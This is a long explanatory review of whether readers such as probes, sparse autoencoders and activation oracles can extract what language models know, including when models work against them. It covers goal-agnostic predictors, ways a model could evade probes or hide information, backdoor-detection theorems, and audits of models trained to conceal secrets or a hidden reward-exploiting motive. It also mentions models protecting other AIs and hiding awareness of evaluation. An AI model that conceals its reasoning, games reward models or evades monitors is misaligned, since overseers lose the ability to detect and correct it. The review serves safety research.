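The penalty is about 0.020 nats for q = 0.6 and about 0.0002 nats for q = 0.51, so a bias one-tenth the size has about one-hundredth the penalty.

Small biases are also hard for people to detect. porby has suggested testing predictors for goals by comparing their predictions with what actually follows, since a goal should push the errors in one direction. Distinguishing a stated probability of 0.6 from a true frequency of 0.5 by two standard errors takes about 100 cases, while distinguishing 0.51 from 0.5 takes about 10,000. porby worries that a dangerous goal might need only a bias too small to distinguish from noise.

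To address this, porby proposes an experiment that trains one model to pursue a goal and another to distinguish the first model's outputs from those of an unbiased predictor. If the first model can achieve its goal without being caught, developers shouldn't rely on finding bias after the fact.

Rare biases are also a problem. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5 in one prediction out of a billion, its average loss rises by only 0.00000000002 nats. Training would still push against the bias, but only if it included that case, and no one could detect the bias from an overall measure of accuracy.

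### Obscure activations cost nothing

Log loss depends only on outputs. Suppose we change a network so that one layer reverses the sign of a number and the next layer reverses it back. The predictions don't change, so neither does the loss, but a probe fitted to the original network now reads that number with the wrong sign.

Refitting the probe would solve that, but other codes are harder to read. A network could represent "the diamond is safe" by giving two numbers the same sign and "the diamond is gone" by giving them opposite signs. No weighted sum of the two numbers separates these cases. A later layer could still decode the numbers and make the same predictions as before, so training on prediction would not penalise the network for using this code.

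The case for readable internals therefore rests on the model having no motive to choose an obscure code, not on the penalty that keeps goals out of its predictions. porby does point out that a network has limited room, so training tends to trim computation that doesn't help it predict, which pushes weakly toward readability. But the most compact code may not be readable by a probe, and a goal-agnostic model won't deliberately make its activations clear.

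### How goals could get in

A strong predictor may contain an optimiser, a part that searches for the best answer to some problem. If this part acquired its own goal, recognised that it was in training, and predicted well only to avoid correction, it would have a motive to hide. Its good predictions would also protect it from being trained away.

porby accepts that a neural network could be like this but doubts that training would find its way there. Before the subsystem was capable enough to recognise training, its goal would spoil some predictions and training would weaken it. Later it would have to change from predicting to pretending too quickly for training to push back. It would also have to predict as well as before while doing a more complicated job. porby strongly doubts both, along with the assumption that predictors tend towards an optimiser whose target is so easy to change.

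The risk of a hidden subsystem with its own goal depends on how much computation the network can do between input and output. In an extreme case, porby imagines a network that simulates a world whose inhabitants make each prediction, and one of them might guess that the world is simulated. Ordinary language models can do much less between input and output. This makes a hidden subsystem seem unlikely, but nobody has measured how unlikely. The argument also assumes that an early, clumsy version of the goal would affect predictions on the training data.

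A simulated character might try to change the model that simulates it, which researchers call gradient hacking. Nothing a character says becomes part of a fixed training set, but if the model writes some of its own training data, a character could in principle choose words that change the model's behaviour on inputs nobody tests. porby thinks this would be much harder for a character that can't inspect the model's weights and the training procedure, and advises against giving it that access, but can't prove that a character couldn't succeed through observation and guesswork.

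If a simulated character needs many tokens to work out a deception, people can watch the plan develop in the text. A far more powerful network might simulate the character's whole train of thought in one pass through its layers and output only the resulting word. porby concedes that prediction training would favour this ability if the network could learn it, since it would help to predict deceptive people.

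But good prediction also limits such a character. The person who wrote the original text was not inside a simulator, so a character that noticed it was in one and acted on that would write something different, and the loss would go up. This works only where the training data are good enough to expose the difference, so porby prefers to limit how much reasoning fits into each step. A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only so many operations in sequence, so longer reasoning has to go through the text, where people can inspect it.

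**Untested inputs.** We can infer little from training about how a model behaves on inputs that are nothing like its data. porby expects mostly noise there, with some pockets of behaviour that resemble various kinds of agents, but sees no reason for those agents to share a goal. A hidden subsystem could give them a shared goal, which brings back the earlier objection. As a precaution, developers could train a second model to recognise the kinds of input they have tested, and run the predictor only on those. porby expects this to be almost useless against a strong adversary.

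Some predictions also help cause what they predict. If a trusted model forecasts a run on a bank, customers may rush to withdraw their money, and if it forecasts calm, they may not. Both forecasts can be correct, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the model should give. porby replies that even a short prompt usually contains enough information to favour one answer, and that a model would already need a consistent goal to keep choosing harmful answers.

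porby offers no proof of any of this, but puts the chance that reality will turn out closer to this view than to the critics' at about 90%, assuming AI development stays on its likeliest path. Small experiments can't show that future language models will be goal-agnostic. They could show that a supposedly goal-agnostic predictor isn't, and porby says that such a result would be a huge reason to reconsider.

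### The human simulator remains

Even if porby is right and the SmartVault's predictor has no goals, training could still produce a human simulator, because the labels people can supply fit both kinds of reporter. For this reason, Friedl and colleagues extend their impossibility theorems to non-agentic systems.

A target that doesn't resist makes the problem easier to work on. It won't adapt to defeat a reader that already works, so researchers can train many readers and compare them without worrying that the target has learned to fool them all. Similarly, porby argues that several independent automatic monitors, any of which can halt the system, have a reasonable chance of working when no adversary is looking for the gap they share. The monitors could still share a blind spot by accident, as human simulators trained on the same labels would.

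### Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a related system called Scientist AI, built around a predictor with no goals. That June he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that then had 15 researchers, to develop it (Campus Technology, *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*, 2025). *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, the ways a system can act on the world. The design aims for as much intelligence as possible while limiting the other two. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio makes the same comparison as porby, saying that the predictor, like the laws of physics, would have no preference about what happens.

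The two disagree about ordinary language models. porby thinks training on a wide range of text is the best available way to achieve goal agnosticism. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, think that learning to imitate people plausibly means learning to imitate their drives, including self-preservation. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that this could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AIs.

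porby could answer that these drives belong to the characters. But nearly everyone who writes has a drive to survive, so it is one of the preferences most likely to survive the averaging over many agents. The disagreement comes down to whether programs, measurements and other material without such drives are enough to keep them conditional. Bengio and colleagues prefer not to take the chance, and their predictor would not start from a pretrained language model.

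One proposal is to rewrite the training data to separate facts from what people say. "The Earth orbits the Sun" can appear as a fact, while a flat-earther's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards appears only as a record that a certain source made it on a certain date. The predictor must then treat the claim's truth as one possible explanation of why the source made it. After training, people could ask the predictor for the probability that a person would say something or the probability that it is true.

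This is a direct attempt to separate the two answers that a reporter may confuse. It works only if the predictor learns that "X is true" refers to the truth of X, rather than to what well-informed people would assert. Bengio and colleagues expect this because a single fact can compactly explain statements from many sources, but they describe it as an assumption to test. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to a similar hope, that a direct translator will be simpler than a human simulator. The assumption is least secure for tampering that nobody has ever noticed, since no source has written about it.

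Another requirement is consequence-invariant training. Developers must not reward the predictor, or choose between saved versions of it, based on what happens after people use its predictions. The predictor can still learn to forecast those effects. Full invariance would rule out using accurate forecasts to steer events, as in a mathematical example where a marker moves one step left or right at a time. Publishing any chance of moving right between 25% and 75% makes that the actual chance. A predictor could therefore steer the marker toward position 5 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker was to the left of 5 and 25% whenever it was to the right, and all its forecasts would be accurate.

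Consequence-invariance requires the forecasts to be mirror images around zero. If the predictor gives a 75% chance of moving right at position 3, it must give a 75% chance of moving left at position −3. This prevents it from steering the marker to 5 from both sides. Bengio and colleagues point out that it could still steer the marker to zero, because that policy is its own mirror image. In practice, they require this symmetry only of the training process, since a partly trained predictor will make lopsided errors.

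They also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The predictor is meant to work with a guardrail that blocks an output if the predicted risk of harm is too high. A predictor counts as dangerous if it would cause serious harm despite the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues expect such harm to require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users, with 100 wrong safety judgements for each. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

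A hidden optimiser would make all those errors for the same reason, so it is wrong to assume independence in the case people fear most. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The theorem does need C × R to be small, and they acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly in practice. They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal that favours dangerous predictors. Like porby, they argue that nothing in training favours goals, but don't show that training never produces them.

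The bound also concerns predictions, not activations, so a network that scrambled its internals without changing any answer would have the same loss and count as equally safe. To rely less on reading internals, the design has the system write out, in plain language, the intermediate claims behind its more careful predictions. It gives each claim a probability, which feeds into the final answer. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network may still hold beliefs it can't express in words, and they consider the latent-knowledge problem only partly mitigated. Bengio says the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie.

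More recently, Bengio has extended the design and now believes the same predictor could power a capable agent without losing its guarantees. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, critics doubt it would be as sound in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, researchers were still building the system in November 2026, so nobody can yet test whether its activations are easier to read than an ordinary language model's.

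## What changes when the model works against its reader?

A goal-agnostic model has no reason to disguise its activations, but a model with goals may have one. If people who read it correctly would stop it from achieving its goals, it benefits from being misread. Test results then predict much less reliably how well a reader will work in use.

Suppose a probe catches 99% of the harmful plans in a test set. If the next harmful plan is like a random draw from that set, the probe will probably catch it too. But suppose a model can think of 1,000 plans that would serve its goal equally well, the probe misses ten of them, and the model can work out which ten. It will pick one of those, and the probe will miss it. Researchers fitted the probe to examples from models that weren't trying to beat it, but this model chooses its plan because the probe gets it wrong. Even if the probe missed only one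 of the 1,000 plans, the model could still choose that one.

The model can do this by choosing among plans, without changing its activations. A model with more control might keep the plan it would otherwise choose and change how it represents that plan. Both strategies depend heavily on how much information the model has about its reader. If it can't distinguish the ten plans that escape detection from the other 990, it has a 1% chance of picking one of them.

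### Would such a reader require solving alignment?

porby goes further, claiming that a reader able to inspect a strong and possibly adversarial model would require solving most of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. porby says this in passing and doesn't argue for it at length, but the reasoning isn't hard to reconstruct. People could trust the reader only if it kept working whatever the model tried, including tricks that no human had thought of. With a reader that good, developers could ask whether a plan was safe or whether a model meant to obey them, and reject whatever failed.

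This reasoning supports the claim that the reader would take developers most of the way to alignment, but it doesn't show that they would have to solve alignment before building one. They might also need only something narrower, such as a device that answers a single question about a single model. For decision trees, a simple type of program described below, there is a proof that a very crude check can detect tampering without identifying the program's purpose. So porby's claim is plausible for a reader that can answer any question about any capable model, but it doesn't rule out useful partial readers.

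### What the model would need

To mislead its reader on purpose, a model would need to know that somebody might be reading it, want something that the reader could prevent, and have some influence over its own activations or training.

The evidence on how well models understand their own situation is mixed. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where it believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked leading models which model they were, without the system prompt that normally tells them. They named the right family, such as Claude, but not the version or tier. Claude Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 rated their own capabilities about equally, and models barely changed their estimates even after they had web access and could run code to test themselves. A model can suspect that people read its activations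 without knowing its version number, but to judge whether it could fool them, it would need a fairly accurate idea of its own abilities.

As porby argues, almost any goal about the outside world could give a model a motive to work against its reader. The model wouldn't need a separate goal of avoiding being read.

A model has limited influence over its own internals. It doesn't edit its own weights, although its outputs can affect training if developers reward them or add them to the training data. Researchers have optimised models so that readers fail while the behaviour the readers were meant to detect persists. Networks that defeat readers therefore exist, but a model trying to become one on its own would have much less control over its weights than those researchers had.

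### Can models sense or steer their own activations?

In neurofeedback, people watch a live measure of their brain activity and learn to change it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes a version for language models. The models saw sentences, each with a label computed from the models' own activations, then had to write a new sentence that would receive a given label. They succeeded, which looked like evidence that they could control their internal states.

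Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, pointed out a simpler explanation. If the sentences with one label all describe kind acts, a model can write about another kind act without special access to its activations. They made four Llama and Qwen models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns, with only a score as feedback, so that nothing could change except the model's processing. On a test of sentiment, the activations drifted towards "positive" whether the score rewarded positive readings, negative readings or nothing in particular. The few statistically significant effects across all their tests were small and didn't hold from one model or dataset to the next.

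In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested models both when they wrote their own sentences and when the sentence was fixed. They used 42 measures of activations, scaled so that ordinary sentences span about 100 points. When Gemma 4 31B wrote its own sentences, it moved its scores 24 points in the requested direction within 20 turns. But it moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so it had apparently just learned which sentences scored well. With the sentence fixed, seven of ten models showed no control. After 30 turns, the other three scored 1.8, 1.1 and 0.4 points higher when trying to raise the score than when trying to lower it.

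Baldelli and colleagues then replaced these measures with probes for deception and five other concepts, and used sentences that the probes already flagged. On average over the probes, no model lowered its score when asked to, though one could raise it slightly. Letting the models reason before each answer gave them no lasting control. The scores for the same sentence drifted by tens of points over a conversation, even when the feedback was random. For these models, the probes' ordinary unreliability was a far bigger problem than deliberate interference.

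A model that can choose its words therefore has much more influence over its scores than one that has to steer its activations while its words stay fixed. This matters for the earlier example, in which the model beat the probe just by choosing a plan. But Baldelli and colleagues showed the models a score after every turn, which a model in ordinary use wouldn't see. They also didn't test free writing against the safety probes.

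Models control their activations better when researchers tell them what to think about. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, and the word showed up more strongly in their activations. When told not to think about the word, they represented it less strongly, but still more than if nobody had mentioned it. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) turns this into a benchmark with 50 neutral sentences and concepts such as bread. Baldelli and colleagues report that in a broad study of this kind by Kowalski and colleagues, almost every model could strengthen a concept on request. When told to avoid the concept, the models reduced it to the level it would have had without any mention, but no lower.

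A model could presumably control its activations better if it could sense them. Lindsey used "concept injection" to test whether models can sense their activations. He added a pattern that represents a concept, such as writing in capital letters, to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Some Claude models noticed and named the concept, though not reliably.

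In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question what this kind of success means. A model might report an injection because it can tell that its activations were altered, or just because something seems odd. They added a condition that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt, without altering its activations. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in this condition too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. They also re-examined the 2025 labelling task and found that classifiers given only the input text predicted some of the labels as well as the models did.

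Other evidence of introspection is harder to dismiss. Kulveit (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied that earlier injections had occurred, even though its activations showed signs of having detected them. After the prompt explained how introspection in AI models works, the share of injections it reported rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the circuit that detects injections. The circuit is absent from the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and develops in later training on people's preferences between answers. If that holds generally, models gain the ability from being trained as assistants rather than from learning to predict text. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models also have privileged access to their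 own policies, which means they know things about their future behavior that an outside observer can't easily infer.

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) reviewed a year of injection experiments and repeated them on a wide range of models. Shiller, who works at the AI-welfare organisation Eleos AI, called the results "fairly messy" and concluded that other factors could account for much of the apparent introspection. But the models most likely to be able to introspect belong to the leading companies, and outsiders can't run these tests on them. The public evidence that models have little control over their activations comes mostly from open models of modest size, so it gives limited reassurance about the most capable ones.

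### Information that a reader can't use

Hiding information doesn't require deleting it. An encrypted message contains everything in the original, but someone without the key learns almost nothing from it. Standard information theory treats the encrypted message and the original as equally informative because it puts no limit on how much the recipient can compute. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure that accounts for limits on the recipient's computation.

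Let X be the target model's activations and Y the fact to be read, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. V is the set of readers allowed, for example all linear probes. Each reader assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true one. H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that readers in V can achieve without seeing the activations, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest they can achieve after seeing them. The usable information is the difference:

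I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Suppose the diamond is safe half the time. Without the activations, a reader's best answer is a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of 1 bit. If the best linear probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct answer every time, its loss is about 0.15 bits, so the activations contain about 0.85 bits of information that linear probes can use.

In the code described earlier, two numbers have the same sign for "safe" and opposite signs for "gone". If each number is 1 or −1 equally often, the usable information for linear probes is 0 bits. If V also includes readers that multiply the two numbers, it is 1 bit, even though the activations are the same. So when even the best probe of a given kind fails, people can conclude at most that probes of that kind can't use the information.

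If V includes every possible function, the measure becomes mutual information, the standard measure. Xu and colleagues use encryption to show how much the two measures can differ. For readers that can process language but can't break codes, an encrypted text contains almost no usable information. Decrypting the text increases its usable information, even though computation can never increase mutual information.

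People might respond by allowing much more powerful readers, but these need more data. Xu and colleagues prove that one can estimate usable information from a sample. Their error bound shrinks as the sample grows and widens as V, the set of allowed readers, becomes more complex. The proof assumes that the sample comes from the same distribution as the cases of interest. An adversarial model would break that assumption if it behaved normally while people collected the sample and hid information only when it mattered.

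### Detecting a planted trigger

Encryption works because the reader doesn't have the key. But auditors with full access to a model have all its weights, including whatever it uses to decode its own activations, so it might seem that they could always recover hidden information with enough effort.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, prove results about a related problem. A backdoor is a change that makes a program behave differently on particular inputs, called triggers. They use it as an analogy for a model that cooperates when it sees signs of being in training and stops cooperating when those signs are missing. Their question is whether someone with a complete description of a program can tell that the current input is a trigger. They set it up as a game:

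1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f that answers 0 or 1. The function must belong to a certain class, such as decision trees below a given size.
2. Chance selects a trigger x* from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, and can disagree on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

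The attacker knows the defender's strategy in advance. A defender who guesses wins half the time.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ allows for a constant factor and d is the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender samples the function's answers to random inputs, uses them to predict how a function in this class would answer the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the actual answer. Each prediction uses few enough samples that they will probably miss the inputs where f and f* disagree. The defender makes many predictions from fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If d is 1,000 and the functions disagree on at most one input in a million, each prediction can use 200,000 samples, and the proof limits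 the defender's failure rate to about 1.5%.

This guarantee is weak for large neural networks. Their VC dimension usually grows at least in proportion to their number of weights, so a model with billions of weights would have to misbehave on far fewer than one input in a billion for the theorem to guarantee much. The general strategy also takes exponential time, but a fast version exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples.

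However, Christiano and colleagues prove that if the class of possible programs contains all logic circuits of reasonable (polynomial) size, no fast (polynomial-time) defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss, even with the full circuit and the suspicious input. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that programs can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can tell which of two programs with identical behaviour was the original. Cryptographers have constructed such a scrambler from well-studied assumptions. So even complete access to a model's workings doesn't guarantee that people can find what is hidden in it.

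Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree checks one bit of the input after another until it reaches an answer, and the defender only has to count the checks. Suppose inputs are uniformly random, the original tree and the attacker's version each have at most 1,000 endpoints, and their answers differ on fewer than 2⁻⁴⁰ of all inputs, about one in a trillion. If both trees reached an answer on the trigger within 20 checks, at least 2⁻⁴⁰ of all inputs would follow the same two paths and get the same conflicting answers, which is more than the attacker is allowed. So at least one tree must make more than 20 checks. The original tree does that for fewer than one random input in 2,000, so a count above 20 almost certainly means the attacker has tampered with the tree.

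Of all these defences, this is the closest to reading activations, because it examines how the program reached its answer and doesn't need to learn what the program normally does. Christiano and colleagues call it "mechanistic". They also describe a logical formula on which a similar check fails. The formula differs from a simple one on a single input, yet every combination of values that reaches any of its gates is also common on random inputs, so a monitor that checks each gate for unusual activity would detect nothing. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the anomaly.

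All of the successful defences require the trigger to be chosen at random after the attacker has committed to f. Christiano and colleagues explain that an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. A deceptive model has no such restriction, because the inputs on which it misbehaves depend on its architecture and training. Christiano and colleagues also find it unsatisfying to rely on learning to defend against deception that a similar learning process produced.

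The theorem about circuits doesn't apply directly to trained models. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction. They consider it much more plausible that a trained network would be obscure in a less formal sense, and no theorem establishes how hard that obscurity would be to undo.

### What still favours the reader

An adversarial model has to use the information it hides. If it plans to steal the diamond, its later layers must be able to work out the diamond's location from the activations. A reader with the same capacity as those layers could in principle do the same, so the usable information can't be close to zero for every reader of practical size. Concealment is therefore harder for such a model than for one asked to copy a sentence without thinking about bread, because the copying doesn't require thinking about bread.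 A model can't discard its plan and still carry it out, though it might let the plan fade for a while and reconstruct it later.

People still have to find that reader, because the later layers turn the information into actions rather than answers to questions about diamonds. Training on the easy cases may still produce a human simulator.

The model also has little chance to develop a lasting code. Its weights stay fixed during a conversation, so it loses anything it learns there about steering its activations when the conversation ends, unless it can save notes or developers train on the transcript.

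Finally, the attacker in the game knows the defender's strategy, but in practice auditors can freeze a model's weights and then train new readers that it has never encountered. To hide from all of them, the model would need activations that mislead methods it can't anticipate. If three readers each miss 10% of harmful plans and their misses are independent, only 0.1% of the plans get past all three, but if they all miss the same plans, 10% still do.

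Acting last wouldn't help the defender against the cryptographic construction, since a single attacker defeats every fast strategy. Knowing how the attacker built the function would help, and Christiano and colleagues note that a defender with the secret key used to make the original function could easily find the trigger. Developers have comparable information about their own models, including the training data and any copies they saved during training. It is an open question whether that is enough to expose a trigger in a trained network, and Christiano and colleagues suggest studying versions of the game in which the defender knows more about how the function was made.

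## How well do readers do on models trained to conceal something?

Researchers can't easily obtain a model that hides information without being trained to, so they train models to keep secrets and test whether an auditor can uncover them. The auditor may be a person or another language model. Some auditors can read the target's activations, while others can only prompt it. A reader adds little if a clever prompt exposes the secret just as often.

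### Secrets that a model uses and denies

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying they know it. A Gemma 2 9B model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes it. A Llama 3.3 70B model receives an ordinary request and an instruction encoded in Base64 as a string of letters and digits. It follows both without revealing what the string means. Another Gemma model answers personal questions as though it knows the user is a woman (or, in a second version, a man), but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The Gemma models had to infer the word or the gender, because neither is stated outright in their training data.

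On tasks that require the secret, the trained models scored far above the original models, and about as well as original models that had the secret in their prompts. So the trained models have the information they deny having.

The auditor was a smaller language model that saw one exchange with the secret-keeper and the output of one tool. It got one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. Two of the tools read the model's internals: the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder (SAE). The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an activation from a middle layer, which shows which words are most likely at that point in the computation. An SAE splits each activation into a few active "features" from a large dictionary learned without labels. The auditor saw a description of each feature, or the words closest to it.

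In ordinary conversations, where the replies already contained clues, both tools improved the auditor's guesses in most cases. They did not help when applied to the original, untrained models, except slightly on Base64, which Llama could already partly decode.

Prompting worked better when the auditor demanded the secret directly. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In a variant, the model writes the user's next message, because secrecy training may affect only what it writes as the assistant. These attacks worked more than 90% of the time when the secret was the encoded instruction or the user's gender. The logit lens and SAEs also improved on the transcript alone, but by less. Almost every method failed to reveal the secret word, though prefills did notably better when Cywiński and colleagues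 asked for it in another language.

This comparison put the tools that read internals at a disadvantage, because a model can refuse to name a word without representing it anywhere in its activations. Cywiński and colleagues give this as the reason for the tools' lower scores. They didn't try the prompting attacks on ordinary conversations, where the models had to use their secrets, so it isn't known which approach would have done better there. Activation oracles later did better than these tools on similar models, but they still usually missed the secret word.

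### Concealment that came with the model

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used these models in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* because no experimenter had planted the concealment. The models sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have the information.

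They generated 960 questions on 12 subjects, kept the 100 that Qwen3 32B answered least accurately, and set aside 10 of those for tuning their methods. For the other 90, they collected more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini. They then counted how many of these facts Qwen3 32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking mentioned or contradicted.

Several methods got much more out of the models:

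- **Completing a document.** They dropped the usual chat format and gave the model a document in which a "censored Chinese AI" answers a question badly. The document breaks off at the words "Unbiased AI:", and the model fills in the better answer.
- **Filling the context.** They put 16 of the model's own truthful answers to unrelated questions before the sensitive one.
- **Training on honesty.** They fine-tuned the model on examples of honest behaviour that had nothing to do with China.

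Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model's answers contained 26% of the facts without any help and 73% after the honesty training. None of the training examples mentioned the sensitive subjects, so the facts must have come from the model itself. Document completion and filling the context also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, though no method removed every falsehood.

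Some of these methods seem to weaken the censorship without making the model more honest. For instance, filling the context with random chat also helped. The attack in which the model writes the user's next message was very effective on the gender model, but it made the Qwen models less honest than they were with no attack. An auditor therefore can't assume that a prompt that exposed one secret will expose another.

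Casademunt and colleagues also tested ways to detect false answers. Their linear probes closely followed the Apollo recipe of pairing each statement with an honest and a dishonest instruction. These probes did nearly as well as asking the model to judge its own answer on the smaller model, but worse on Qwen3 32B. The researchers had chosen the wording of the instructions partly by performance on the ten tuning questions, so the probes were partly tuned to the subject. They also looked for hidden facts with SAEs but found no clear evidence that these helped, because most of the features just reflected the words in the text.

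The censored model was surprisingly good at judging answers that Casademunt and colleagues presented as another model's work, and was almost as accurate as GPT-4.1-mini. But when they asked the smaller model whether its own last response had been inaccurate, it answered yes more often after truthful responses than after false ones.

A model that correctly labels its own false answers isn't concealing the truth very thoroughly. Its training taught it to give certain answers to certain questions, but apparently not to hide the facts more generally. A model with a goal that depended on the lie would have reason to mislabel its answer too. The censored models are more natural examples of concealment than models trained to keep a planted secret, but they are not much closer to an adversarial model.

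### A hidden motive

In 2025 Anthropic gave auditors a harder task than finding a single secret word. They had to find the reason behind dozens of odd habits in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. During training, a separate "reward model" scores a language model's answers. The Haiku model had learned to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users would not want it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Anthropic gave the target this motive. The target read synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. To win, the auditor had to find out that the target knew of these biases and was exploiting them, not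 just notice a quirk such as the chocolate.

Three of four human teams succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* then gave the same problem to AI agents that could talk to the target, search its training data and use tools for reading its internals. A single agent won 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their early guesses, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. (It had also used this game to develop the agents, so they may do worse on a new one.)

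Interpretability tools and training-data search mattered most for winning, but the two overlapped. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the target's own training data, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an SAE trained on the target's data might just be a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

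Anthropic trained natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, only on general text. It reports that agents with these autoencoders and no access to the target model's training data found its hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts. Agents without the autoencoders succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, then found this described as a known bias of reward models in the autoencoder's output.

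This is the clearest success for a language-model reader in any of these audits. But the reader started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained information about the invented study. It could have recalled the study when given an activation related to chocolate, without reading the motive from that activation. The difference may not matter to an auditor who only wants the secret, but it matters for judging whether readers can extract what a target represents. The experiment with invented people showed how easily a reader's own knowledge can be mistaken for the target's.

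The choice of layer also mattered. A reader trained on a layer just before the target's midpoint mentioned reward models, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through described individual biases but not the motive behind them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented study, often found the study almost immediately, so the reader was close to a distraction for them.

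Even at a 15% success rate, about six in seven attempts fail. If attempts were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, ten attempts would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to identify which reports were correct.

### Fifty-six models to audit

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B. They implanted one of 14 behaviours in each, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. One method used only examples of good concealment. The other, KTO, also penalised examples of confession, and it produced models that confessed less readily.

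The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per attempt. Some of its prompting tools came with a helper model that wrote many varied prompts for it. These did best:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with helper | 53.2% |
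| Prefilled replies, with helper | 51.6% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without a helper, the same three prompting tools were no better than chat. The agent did not use raw-text completion in two-thirds of the attempts where it was available, and it often prefilled words that the model would have written anyway.

Tools for reading or altering internals helped mainly on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On KTO models, which nobody had trained to resist a reader, the average fell by 3.5 to 3.8 points compared with chat alone. This is probably because the agent follows up its leads by talking to the model, so it has more trouble telling good leads from bad ones when the model reveals less in conversation.

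Success rates varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found this in one of 16 attempts by chatting, eight with an SAE, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 using prefilled replies with a helper. Another model gave researchers at Anthropic nothing but praise. No tool for reading internals helped the agent find this. But when the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts.

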